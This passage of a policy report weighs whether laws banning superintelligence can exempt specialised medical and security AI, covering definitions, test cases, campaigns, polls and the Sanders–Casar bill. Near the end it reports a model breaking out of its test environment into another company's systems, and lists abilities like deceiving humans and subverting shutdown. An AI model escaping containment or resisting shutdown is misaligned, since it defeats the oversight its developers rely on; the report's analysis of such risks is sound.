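# Separating specialised medical and security AI from general superintelligent systems in law and policy

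## What is being separated from what?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence that far exceeds people across most cognitive tasks. Nobody had built it as of late 2026. Some legislators and campaigners want to restrict or ban it before anyone does, and in many of their proposals they promise to leave specialised AI alone, usually naming medicine and sometimes security. That promise is difficult to keep, even though a program that reads mammograms has little in common with a superintelligence, because developers now build many specialised tools from the same general models that worry supporters of a ban.

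### The kinds of AI at issue

Specialised AI, also called narrow AI, is a system for one task or one field, such as reading scans or predicting the structures of proteins. A chess program is the standard example. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, put self-driving cars in the same class, so "narrow" describes the field of work and has nothing to do with how hard the work is. (Their document came out of a meeting that Singapore convened in May 2026, with more than 100 contributors from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society.)

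A general-purpose model learns from broad data and performs many kinds of task, and developers can adapt it to more. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are examples. A model can be general-purpose without being human-level. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of over 100 independent experts, calls the abilities of such models "jagged". At the start of 2026 they could answer graduate-level science questions but could still miscount the objects in a picture.

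Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive tasks. Researchers disagree about the details, and some of the disagreements would matter in a statute. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Casper and colleagues require a system to do most cognitive work as well as humans and to be highly autonomous. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework grades performance and breadth and treats autonomy as a separate axis. A machine that could do nearly any office job, but only when someone typed a request, would therefore be AGI under DeepMind's framework but arguably not under Casper and colleagues' definition.

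Definitions of superintelligence also vary. Casper and colleagues define it as AI that can do any cognitive work far beyond the level of humans in general. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) compares it with large organisations of people, a much higher bar than any one person. Bills use their own definitions.

An agent is an AI system that plans and carries out many steps towards a goal with little human direction. It might write files, act on the web or hand work to other agents. Agents can be narrow or general, and a general-purpose model becomes an agent only when someone sets it up as one.

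### From model to product

A model is a program that turns inputs into outputs. Modern models consist mostly of numbers called weights, which set the strength of the connections in a neural network. People buy and use systems, or products, which combine one or more models with other software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a product that combines several models with a chat window, content processing and web access. Another company can pay for access to GPT-5 and use it to build and sell a customer-service bot. The bot and ChatGPT would have different names, makers and purposes, but both would use the same model.

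To make a general-purpose model, developers first collect and clean an enormous quantity of text, images and other data. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of these examples while an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to reduce errors. For leading models, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but isn't specialised for any particular task.

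The developer then fine-tunes the base model by training it further on data chosen to improve it in one domain, such as a large collection of radiological images. Developers also reward the model for good outputs and penalise it for bad ones. Finally, they can turn a model that answers questions into an agent by adding scaffolding, which is software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and other tools, and lets it pursue a goal over many steps.

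Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Researchers count it in FLOP (floating-point operations) and write it in powers of ten because the numbers are so large. A trillion trillion operations is 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing used in AI, puts OpenAI's GPT-4o at roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶.

Pre-training gives a model its breadth and takes a great deal of computing, while specialising it afterwards takes much less. This is probably part of the reason that people who want a model for a single domain typically fine-tune a general one instead of training a new one from scratch, though there are notable exceptions. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes this pattern. It also observes that the most competent systems in any particular domain are general,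 so the best coding models also know about Roman history and medical diagnosis.

### Five places to draw the line

A law that exempts specialised AI could identify it by its maker's stated use, the range of tasks it can perform, its level of capability, its autonomy, or the resources used to train it. In practice, these criteria can classify the same system differently, so lawmakers can't choose one just because it is the easiest to check.

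The physicist Anthony Aguirre, who campaigns for controllable "tool AI", uses three of the five properties in *Engineering the future*, a chapter of his essay *Keep the Future Human*. He gives an example of a system with each property on its own. A bot that bids in auctions is autonomous but not general or very capable. A small language model is general but not autonomous or very capable. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that mastered the board game Go, is highly capable at one narrow task.

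Stated use is the easiest property to check and the easiest to change, because the maker writes it down. The customer-service bot is narrow by its stated use but not by its breadth, because the model inside it is as general as any on the market, even if the bot's instructions limit it to questions about refunds.

Breadth is hard to measure because there is no agreed way to count tasks. DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 to predict the three-dimensional structure of a protein. Researchers then adapted it to predict whether a small change in a protein disrupts its function, and how several protein chains fit together, as Epoch AI recounts in *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. The number of tasks AlphaFold 2 has therefore depends on whether we count these later uses or only the intended one. Experts disagree about whether this family of models is general-purpose or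 narrow. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts AlphaFold 3 as general-purpose because people can adapt such models to a variety of tasks, while *Keep the Future Human* (2023, later revised) lists AlphaFold as narrow AI. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that ESM3, a protein-design model, is general-purpose under European law. Both labels are defensible, since AlphaFold 3 is versatile within molecular biology but has no use outside it.

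Capability means how well a system performs, usually by comparison with people. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, rates AlphaFold as superhuman at predicting protein structure, more accurate than the most capable scientists. A rule against any superhuman performance would therefore cover AlphaFold and every good chess program, which are the systems that an exemption for specialised AI is supposed to protect.

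Autonomy and breadth can rank two systems in opposite orders. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade autonomy and breadth, which they call generality, on scales from 0 to 5. They give Waymo's self-driving car a 4 for autonomy and a 2 for generality. ChatGPT-3.5, an early version of the chatbot, gets a 2 for autonomy and a 3 for generality. The car would therefore face stricter rules than the chatbot under a law based on autonomy, but looser ones under a law based on breadth.

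A developer can estimate training resources before anyone has used the model, but they are a poor guide to how broad its abilities are. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* that their model, which handles only genetic sequences, took 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, against 3.28 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose language model. According to Epoch AI, the first models to pass 10²³ FLOP were two versions of AlphaGo in 2017, which played only Go. Training compute can also be a poor guide to capability, because a model often does better when it uses more computing on each answer after training. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) gives the example of OpenAI's deep research tool, which may outperform a system pre-trained with 10²⁶ FLOP, despite having used less than that itself.

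### Four test cases

By late 2026 the strongest AI systems were general-purpose models working as agents, and people were already using such models in medicine and security. An exemption for those two fields therefore has to deal with general systems as well as specialised ones. Most of the relevant systems fall into four cases, two general and two specialised.

| | Stated use | Breadth | Capability | Autonomy | Training compute |
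|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour-detection device | Finding tumours on scans | One task | Potentially expert at that task | Low: a radiologist decides | Modest if trained on scans alone; very large if built on a general model |
| Biological design model (AlphaFold, Evo 2) | Biological research | Several tasks, all within biology | Superhuman at some tasks | Very low: scientists choose what to make | Roughly 10²² FLOP for AlphaFold, 2 × 10²⁴ for Evo 2 |
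| General chatbot used by a doctor | General assistance | Very wide | High but uneven | Low: the doctor acts on the answer | Often above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| General agent that finds software flaws | Security work, or nothing in particular | Very wide | High and rising quickly | High | Often above 10²⁵ FLOP |

A tumour-detection device seems easy to classify as specialised by its use, because its maker sells it for one purpose and a radiologist reviews its marks before anything happens to the patient. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that gives treatment directly through connected devices. They treat this as a difference in "efficacy", the power to affect the world, which they grade separately from autonomy. Classification is harder when it also considers how the device was built. One manufacturer might train a small network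 only on scans, while another might fine-tune a general-purpose model on the same scans. A hospital could find the two products indistinguishable, but their training compute would differ greatly, and the second might keep abilities unrelated to tumours.

Biological design models learn from protein or DNA data and predict or design molecules and genomes. The Arc Institute, a research institute in California, released Evo 2, one of the broader models, in February 2025 after training it on 9.3 trillion base pairs of DNA from all domains of life. Brixi and colleagues intended it as a generalist and report that it can both predict the effects of mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer, and write new DNA sequences as long as a small genome. Others have since applied it to Alzheimer's risk and farm-animal genetics. The Arc Institute's *Evo 2: One Year Later* (2026) describes fine-tuning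 the model to design bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and might treat resistant infections; 16 of the 285 designs tested worked. This capability is dual use, meaning that people can use it for harm as well as good.

AlphaFold belongs to the same group, but Evo 2 took about 150 times as much training compute, according to Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes*. Epoch AI divides the group into protein language models and specialised predictors such as AlphaFold for its statistics, and finds that the top protein language models use around ten times the training compute of the specialised predictors. A carve-out for "biological AI" would have to specify whether it covers both kinds of model.

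The user gives the general chatbot its medical purpose. A doctor who types in a patient's symptoms makes it a medical tool, whether or not anyone sold it as one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading general-purpose systems pass medical licensing exams but sometimes fabricate information. The chatbot's autonomy is nominally low because the doctor still makes the decision, but in practice it depends on how carefully the doctor checks the output. The same report warns of "automation bias", the tendency to trust an AI system's output without enough scrutiny.

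The agent that finds software flaws may run on exactly the same model as the doctor's chatbot. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that one underlying model's profile can vary hugely with the tools and environment people give it. The security agent's tools let it read code, run programs and retry failed attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that an agent in one competition identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. By July 2026, Casper and colleagues write, new models had abruptly raised the number of real-world vulnerabilities found in some critical software by over 1,000%. They point in particular to the much stronger cyber skills of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic. Defenders need to find flaws to repair them, but attackers can use the same flaws to break in. Casper and colleagues report that scientists broadly expect offensive abilities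 at this level to spread, in some cases through freely downloadable models with ineffective safeguards, and to disrupt cybersecurity within months.

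## Who wants the separation, and who thinks it is a mistake?

Most people who want to ban superintelligence worry about general agents and would happily keep tumour-detection devices and biological design models. Their opponents doubt that anyone can stop the development of such agents without losing much of what AI could do for medicine.

### The danger of combining three properties

Anthony Aguirre makes the most detailed case for separation. He runs the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI. In *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that AI becomes dangerous when it is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent (by which he means capable) all at once.

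Aguirre's reasoning starts from predictability. A strong chess program makes moves that no human could foresee, but it will only ever play chess. A general model is unpredictable in more ways, because even its developers don't know the full range of things it can do. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to generate text, and it picked up many abilities that its trainers neither intended nor predicted. This unpredictability matters more when a model acts by itself than when it only gives information and a person decides what to do with it. It matters more still if the model is better at the work than the people supervising it. Aguirre adds that only humans currently combine generality, autonomy and intelligence, so a machine that combined them could replace people wholesale.

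Aguirre proposes to "close the Gates" to full AGI and superintelligence. Keep the Future Human would still allow narrow systems, including superhuman ones, and general systems at about human level. It would also allow smart, general but passive "oracles", which answer questions and take no action, although software can turn an oracle into an agent. Aguirre would allow these systems only if people make the important decisions and any system that acts autonomously comes with a guarantee that limits what it can do. By a guarantee he means a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. He also wants strong restrictions on releasing powerful tools for anyone to modify, because users can remove the safety measures.

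Aguirre thinks biologists, chemists and medical researchers with good tools could achieve nearly everything people hope to get from AGI. He admits that curing all diseases would take longer, and he calls this a real cost. But he argues that rushing is the worse mistake, because humanity may not get a second chance, whereas if it waits, it can still build AGI once someone knows how to do so safely, and "almost everyone" will still benefit. I find this persuasive up to a point, but it is least persuasive for people who are already ill, and how much longer cures would take depends on how much medicine can advance with tools alone.

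He similarly argues that a race to AGI would not give the winning country power, because that country could not control what it had built. He suggests that the United States instead fund an "Apollo project" for trustworthy systems, including AI tools that rewrite existing software in a provably secure form and security features built into chips. The former British defence secretary Des Browne (2026) also argues that no government gains from a technology that nobody can control, so all of them could in principle agree to prohibit it.

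### Tool AI and the proposed safety standards

Max Tegmark, an AI researcher at MIT and president of the Future of Life Institute (FLI), defines "tool AI" in *The Hopium Wars* (Tegmark, 2024) as AI that we can control and that helps us accomplish specific goals. His definition does not require the system to be narrow. His examples include AlphaFold and self-driving cars. He also includes today's military AI, arguing that military leaders don't want to lose control of their own technology.

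An autonomous system can therefore be a tool, and a narrow system isn't one if people can't control it. Even AGI would be a tool if somebody worked out how to control it. Until then, Tegmark would hold it back, as American regulators hold back a drug they have not yet approved. So "tool AI" and "specialised AI" are different categories, although campaigners often use the terms interchangeably.

This definition is a problem because it shifts the whole dispute to the meaning of "control". Hardly anyone in the industry argues for building AI that they can't control, but they disagree about how much proof to demand. Tegmark wants companies to supply numerical evidence, and points out that regulators already require a jet engine's failure rate to be below 0.0001% per hour.

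The Future of Life Institute's *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025) combines the two approaches. It requires stronger evidence of control the more of Aguirre's three properties a system has to a high degree. A separate top tier depends only on computing power.

| Tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
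| 1 | Strong in one (AlphaFold, GPT-3) | Nothing | Safety audits by national authorities |
| 2 | Strong in two (OpenAI's o3) | Registration | Official approval of a company study showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level |
| 3 | Strong in all three (AGI) | Approval of a safety and security plan | Mathematical proof that the system meets its requirements, including that people can always switch it off |
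| 4 | Over 10²⁷ FLOP in training, or over 10²⁰ FLOP per second in use | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap | Prohibited until countries agree to lift the cap |

The tiers put the four test cases in a fairly sensible order. An expert-level tumour detector would be in Tier 1, the doctor's chatbot probably in Tier 2, and the agent that finds software flaws probably in Tier 3. Specialised systems would face light rules but no blanket exemption. The compute cap would not affect them at present, since Evo 2 used less than 1/400 of the training compute the cap allows.

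I have two reservations. First, Tier 3 is close to a ban in practice, because Aguirre himself says that such proofs currently work only for quite short programs and simple properties. The standards would therefore cover general agents people already use, as well as any future superintelligence. Second, counting a system's properties ignores what it is good at. A model that was superb at designing dangerous viruses and useless at everything else would be in the same tier as AlphaFold. The model's makers would not have to notify anyone before training it, and the first official check would come at deployment.

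### The campaigns

FLI launched the Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025, the day Bloomberg published *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). In one sentence, the signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.

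The Statement contains no exemption for medicine or security. The promise of one comes from accompanying material, chiefly FLI's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026). The release calls for controllable tools that solve specific problems in health, energy and education. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader who signed, wants such tools developed rapidly to help cure diseases. The actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt wants them used against disease and for national security. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, says the proposal only demands adequate safety measures and isn't a ban in the usual sense.

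The release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. AlphaFold falls outside that definition however good it becomes at biology, so it may not need an exemption. But the prohibition would cover a general model that met the definition, even if doctors relied on it.

In Britain, the campaign group ControlAI praises specialised AIs, "such as those advancing science and medicine", for boosting growth, innovation and public services, but warns that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. More than 100 UK parliamentarians, including the Labour MP Alex Sobel, support the group's *Campaign Statement*, which asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems but not a ban. ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, went further in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026, calling for an international prohibition. He argues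 that superintelligent systems would be agents with their own objectives, unlike nuclear weapons, which remain tools under human control.

A Labour parliamentarian proposes a British law against pursuing superintelligence in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, with the government's AI Security Institute as the likely regulator. The parliamentarian expects that a law aimed only at the most powerful systems could let "specialised and tool-like" AI thrive.

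The House of Lords debated an international moratorium on 29 January 2026, on a question from the Labour peer Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who thanked ControlAI for its support. The debate showed that people can accept the distinction between specialised and general AI and still reject a moratorium (Hansard, 2026). The Bishop of Hereford welcomed AI in medical diagnostics and drug discovery, but feared a machine with independent agency and backed a moratorium. Lord Tarassenko drew the distinction most carefully, but thought that nobody could enforce a moratorium. He was content for the medicines regulator to oversee narrow AI in healthcare, and asked the government to consult on separate rules for general AI. Lord Patel, worried about medical research, argued that scientists need the technology to develop quickly to learn how proteins cause or prevent disease. Lord Markham feared that North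 Korea or al-Qaeda would reach superintelligence first if the West stopped alone.

Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied for the government that existing regulators oversee most AI systems at the point of use, and she declined to speculate about new legislation. Three days earlier, also in Hansard, she had given the medicines regulator's trial scheme for AI medical devices as an example. The government therefore separates uses of AI rather than systems. Under this approach, a tumour-detection device has a specialist regulator, while the model behind a doctor's chatbot has no regulator of its own and is only tested by the AI Security Institute under voluntary agreements with companies. Lord Clement-Jones objected that regulating sector by sector can't work for a system that surpasses humans in every domain, because people would already have lost control of it by then.

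### Microsoft's version

Microsoft wants to build a limited form of AI that it still calls "superintelligence". In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who heads its AI division, published the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* and announced a team to pursue the idea. He describes highly advanced AI that serves people, stays within set limits and tends to focus on particular domains. One of the first goals is "medical superintelligence", meaning expert-level performance across the full range of diagnosis, along with planning and prediction in clinics.

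The company already had a prototype, MAI-DxO, which its researchers tested in June 2025 on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system had to ask questions and order tests before settling on a diagnosis. At its best, it diagnosed about 85% of cases correctly, against about 20% for a group of practising doctors. The comparison somewhat favours the system, because the doctors had to work without colleagues, reference books or search engines.

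MAI-DxO is software that makes a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's o3, play the parts of a panel of doctors; it is not a specialised model. Suleyman's plan therefore differs from the campaigners' proposal more than their shared talk of limits and medicine suggests. Aguirre and Tegmark want the law to stop the most capable general systems until their makers prove that people can control them. Suleyman's plan lets the builder set the limits, and its medical product still depends on general models continuing to improve.

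### The case against a ban

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues that a ban on artificial superintelligence would lead to lost lives and money. Its president, Daniel Castro, issued a statement responding to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced in September 2026. He argues that more capable AI could accelerate medical breakthroughs, that its benefits are already tangible while many of the worst risks are speculative, and that China would not stop developing it just because America did.

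On medicine, FLI answers that developers can get almost all of AGI's promised benefits from tools built for specific problems. Neither side has proved its case. Castro names no treatment that needs superintelligence, and FLI's favourite example, AlphaFold, shows that specialised AI can do a great deal but not that it can do almost everything. Castro's complaint is stronger against the bill's other main part, a pause on "advanced" AI until a new federal regulator sets rules, because the pause could delay systems far short of superintelligence.

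On China, Miotti replies that other countries could monitor and enforce an agreement. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, using machines from a single Dutch firm. Large data centres are also visible from space. He concedes that a treaty would be hard to achieve at present, and that enforcement will get harder as chips and algorithms become more efficient.

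Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, disputes the distinction. In *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a July 2026 reply to Miotti in Persuasion, he notes that an AI that could design a deadly virus could also help develop the vaccine, so a ban on the first ability would forbid the second. He also argues that no test separates a superintelligent system from a current one, or research that leads to superintelligence from research that doesn't, so an effective ban would have to stop all related research and take today's leading models off the market. He would instead regulate what people do with AI.

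The virus example is good, but awkward for both sides. It applies to specialised biological models as much as to general ones, so an exemption for medical AI would not avoid the problem. Kaplan's examples of benefits support his case less well. He gives most space to self-driving cars, which he describes as the very technology his opponents rail against, but Tegmark and FLI both list them among the tools they want to keep. The demand for a perfect test also seems too strict to me. Legislators often use a rough proxy when they can't measure what they care about, and the main issue is how many harmless systems the proxy would catch.

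This dispute rests on a disagreement about whether AI could ever act against its makers' wishes. Kaplan thinks that computers have no goals beyond their instructions. He cites an incident that July, when an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off the model's safeguards and told it to attempt advanced attacks, and the model then finished its task and reported the results. Kaplan takes this as evidence that the model had no aims of its own. I find the incident less comforting, because the model did not need its own aims to do something OpenAI had not intended. It could do so because it was capable, general and acting autonomously.

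Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, shares some of the campaigners' fears but would keep the frontier systems. Writing in Townhall in November 2026, he proposes that each leading developer commit at least 75% of its computing power to serving businesses, researchers and the public. He cites an estimate that they use less than 40% to run their models for any purpose, and that most of the rest goes towards AI that builds its own successors. He also wants President Trump to make curing cancer before the end of his term the goal of the Genesis Mission, a federal science programme to which developers have committed $2.4 billion of computing.

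Thayer's proposal would limit how developers use their computing power, not what their systems can do. This avoids the need to define superintelligence, and evaluators who already work inside the companies could check the figures for computing use. But using a model mostly for work on cancer doesn't make it narrower, and a developer whose total computing power keeps growing could use more of it for self-improvement every year while staying within the 25% limit. The medical benefits are also unproven. Thayer's evidence of what frontier systems can do comes from mathematics, and he says that Americans are entitled to ask which diseases AI has cured.

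### Public opinion

Pollsters have asked about medical AI and about superintelligence, but seldom in the same survey. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey that FLI published, covers both. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) has a question on medical research. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares a ban with other policies. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported a Data for Progress poll on the Sanders and Casar proposal.

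| Poll | Sample | Question, in brief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000 US adults, 29 September to 5 October 2025 | Is curing diseases a good reason to develop expert-level AI? | 83% good, 8% bad |
| Bryson Gillette | Same | Is ending disease, ageing and death a good reason to develop superhuman AI? | 58% good, 22% bad |
| Bryson Gillette | Same | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once shown to be safe and controllable |
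| Annenberg Public Policy Center | 1,330 US adults, February to March 2026 | What impact will AI have on medical research and discoveries over 10 years? | 57% positive, 16% negative |
| AI Policy Institute | 1,007 likely US voters, 10 to 11 June 2026 | Mandatory safety standards, or a ban on systems more powerful than today's? | 66% standards, 21% ban |
| AI Policy Institute | Same | Should companies hold off building smarter-than-human AI until they can show it can be controlled? | 82% agree |
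| Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely US voters, September 2026 | Pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence? | 68% support, 25% oppose |

Americans like the idea of AI in medicine more than they like AI in general. Respondents to a survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) were much more pessimistic about AI's effect on the country as a whole, which 17% expected to be positive and 42% negative.

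Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters to choose between a temporary ban and no regulation, they chose the ban by 63% to 17%, but only 21% wanted a ban when the alternative was mandatory standards. The 68% in the Data for Progress poll is therefore weak evidence that people prefer a ban to regulation. Tegmark's summary of the FLI survey, that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, also favours his side because it excludes only the 5% who wanted development as quickly as possible, while 16% were content with either that or normal business processes. British figures look similar but come from a campaign group. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025), based on a survey with YouGov, reports 73% in favour of halting the quick development of superintelligence.

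These polls are weak evidence of attitudes to specialised AI. Bryson Gillette's survey had no question about narrow medical systems. Its "expert-level AI" is an autonomous system that works across a wide range of tasks, so the 83% approved of a benefit from something close to AGI. The fall from 83% to 58% may also have little to do with superintelligence, because the second question added an end to ageing and death, which not everybody wants. Annenberg asked about "artificial intelligence" without specifying a kind. Some respondents may have been thinking of a program that reads scans and others of a chatbot. A chatbot is plausible because Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 20% of Americans had used AI tools for medical advice.

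## How would the proposed bans on superintelligence treat medical and security AI?

A bill in the US Congress, a draft bill for the UK Parliament and a draft international agreement would each make a ban on superintelligence legally binding. None would restrict an ordinary tumour-detection device. They differ on the other test cases, mostly because each restricts much more than superintelligence. The international draft lets officials exempt medical technology, the UK draft has no medical exemption, and the sponsors of the US bill have not announced one.

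### The American bill

Senator Sanders and Representative Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described it as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate and House versions (S. 5493 and H.R. 10538) were still in committee after the November elections, in which Democrats won both chambers. Unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

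Under the Sanders bill, a system counts as artificial superintelligence if it beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, according to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026). Even a narrow system qualifies if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity.

The breadth test, like the definition in the Future of Life Institute's press release, excludes AlphaFold and other specialised AI without an exemption. General models are harder to classify because the sponsors' press release does not specify which humans to compare them with. The strongest chatbots of late 2026 arguably qualify already if the comparison is with an average adult, but they don't if it is with the best expert in each field.

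The sponsors narrowed this definition before they introduced the bill. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that match or exceed people across "a broad range" of domains or tasks, and systems that could easily be modified to do so. That would have threatened most general models. The phrase about modification was a particular problem for medical products, because a general model restricted to one medical task could still be easy to change back.

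The disempowerment test doesn't require a system to be general, but the system must be able to plan as well as act. A biological design model can write the genome of a virus but can't decide to make or release one, so it should fall outside the test. But the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, leaves out planning and describes a system with sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity. Under that wording, a specialised model might qualify if its designs were dangerous enough.

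### Precursors

The bill separately bans any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. Del Schlangen explained in the libertarian magazine Reason in November 2026 that the bill lists six such characteristics and that having any one of them is enough for a system to be banned. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside their own organisation.

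Reason and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) between them identify five of the six:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting round restrictions to hack into computers
- giving "uplift" to the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions

The sixth may be the ability to subvert shutdown commands. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders gave this as an example of the dangerous abilities the bill would prohibit.

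None of the five depends on breadth, so specialised AI loses the protection that the main definition gives it. Biological design models are the most exposed. Uplift is a matter of degree, and a model that designs viruses to kill resistant bacteria gives at least some help to a person who wants to design a different virus. The sponsors seem to have this work in mind, because they complain in their press release that AI models can create never-before-seen viruses. They don't name a model, but Evo 2's bacteriophages fit the description. The ban extends to funding, so it could also apply to a medical charity that paid for a future model like Evo 2.

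The terms "deception" and "self-modification" are vague enough to cover simple software. A poker program deceives when it bluffs, and a tumour-detection device that keeps learning from new scans arguably modifies its own functions. Both products might escape the ban if courts treat the phrase "could lead to" superintelligence as a separate test. If courts instead assume that everything on the list meets that test, the makers would have to rely on prosecutors' good sense.

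### The pause and the penalties

Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about the technology's potential for "medical breakthroughs", according to Roll Call. The pause would apply to systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, Stan reports. This threshold is a hundredth of the cap in the Future of Life Institute's proposed standards, but nearly all specialised AI still falls below it. Evo 2 used less than a quarter of the threshold and AlphaFold roughly a thousandth, while GPT-4o used almost four times the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, also falls below it, so the pause would not separate specialised from general AI exactly.

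Medical products built on general models are the difficult case. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model like GPT-4o on radiological images. If regulators counted only the fine-tuning, the company could continue. If they counted all the training behind the finished weights, the product would be an advanced AI system and the company would have to stop working on it.

The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Read literally, the staffing condition could make the pause long, because few government departments are ever fully staffed. After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. It would also have to submit plans before development and get approval before public deployment. A medical product that counted as advanced AI would presumably need that approval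 as well as whatever a medical regulator required.

Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution. Schlangen points out that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations. This makes the vague terms riskier. A biologist who isn't sure whether a model provides "uplift" can't rely on good intentions, and a cautious university lawyer might well advise dropping the project.

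Neither the one-page summary nor the sponsors' press releases mention an exemption for medicine, research or government. It is particularly unclear whether the bill would apply to the federal government. American courts usually presume that the word "person" in a statute excludes it, but the press release refers to any "person or entity". Unless the bill's definitions answer the question, a court would have to decide whether the National Security Agency could build a hacking agent that was illegal for everyone else.

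### Would the bill outlaw AI that people already use?

Schlangen argues that the bill would ban today's models if its sponsors are right about what those models can do. The sponsors claim in their press release that the models can get around restrictions to hack into computers and can automate research to build smarter AI. Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors.

Schlangen accepts that people could argue about what "greatly" accelerating research means. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. It is debatable whether a doubling counts as "greatly" accelerating research. But a system also meets the definition if it can "automate" research, a word the definition does not qualify.

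The sponsors would regard some of this as intended. In the press release, Casar says that the bill would "immediately halt" other dangerous capabilities, such as developing biochemical weapons and AI that builds new AI in place of people. The sponsors also want the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which suggests that a model could stay in use without them. A doctor could then keep using a chatbot whose maker had removed its ability to hack, but only if developers can take one skill out of a general model and leave the rest. The sponsors have not announced a grace period, so it is unclear what the doctor would do in the meantime.

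Schlangen's reading is the more natural one, and it is hard to reconcile with Casar's hopes for medicine. The bill may still be defensible, since a legislator who thinks today's models are dangerous may want them off the market. But a voter who supported a ban on superintelligence might be surprised to lose a chatbot. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit, but he wanted "a more measured approach".

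An exemption for testing or security research would be awkward for the bill's sponsors, because it might have covered some of the work that alarmed them. They justify the bill by citing the OpenAI break-in at Hugging Face and similar incidents involving models from Anthropic and Meta. According to MeriTalk, the Anthropic models were in outside evaluators' test environments, and Meta blamed a mistake in setting up a test.

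### The British draft

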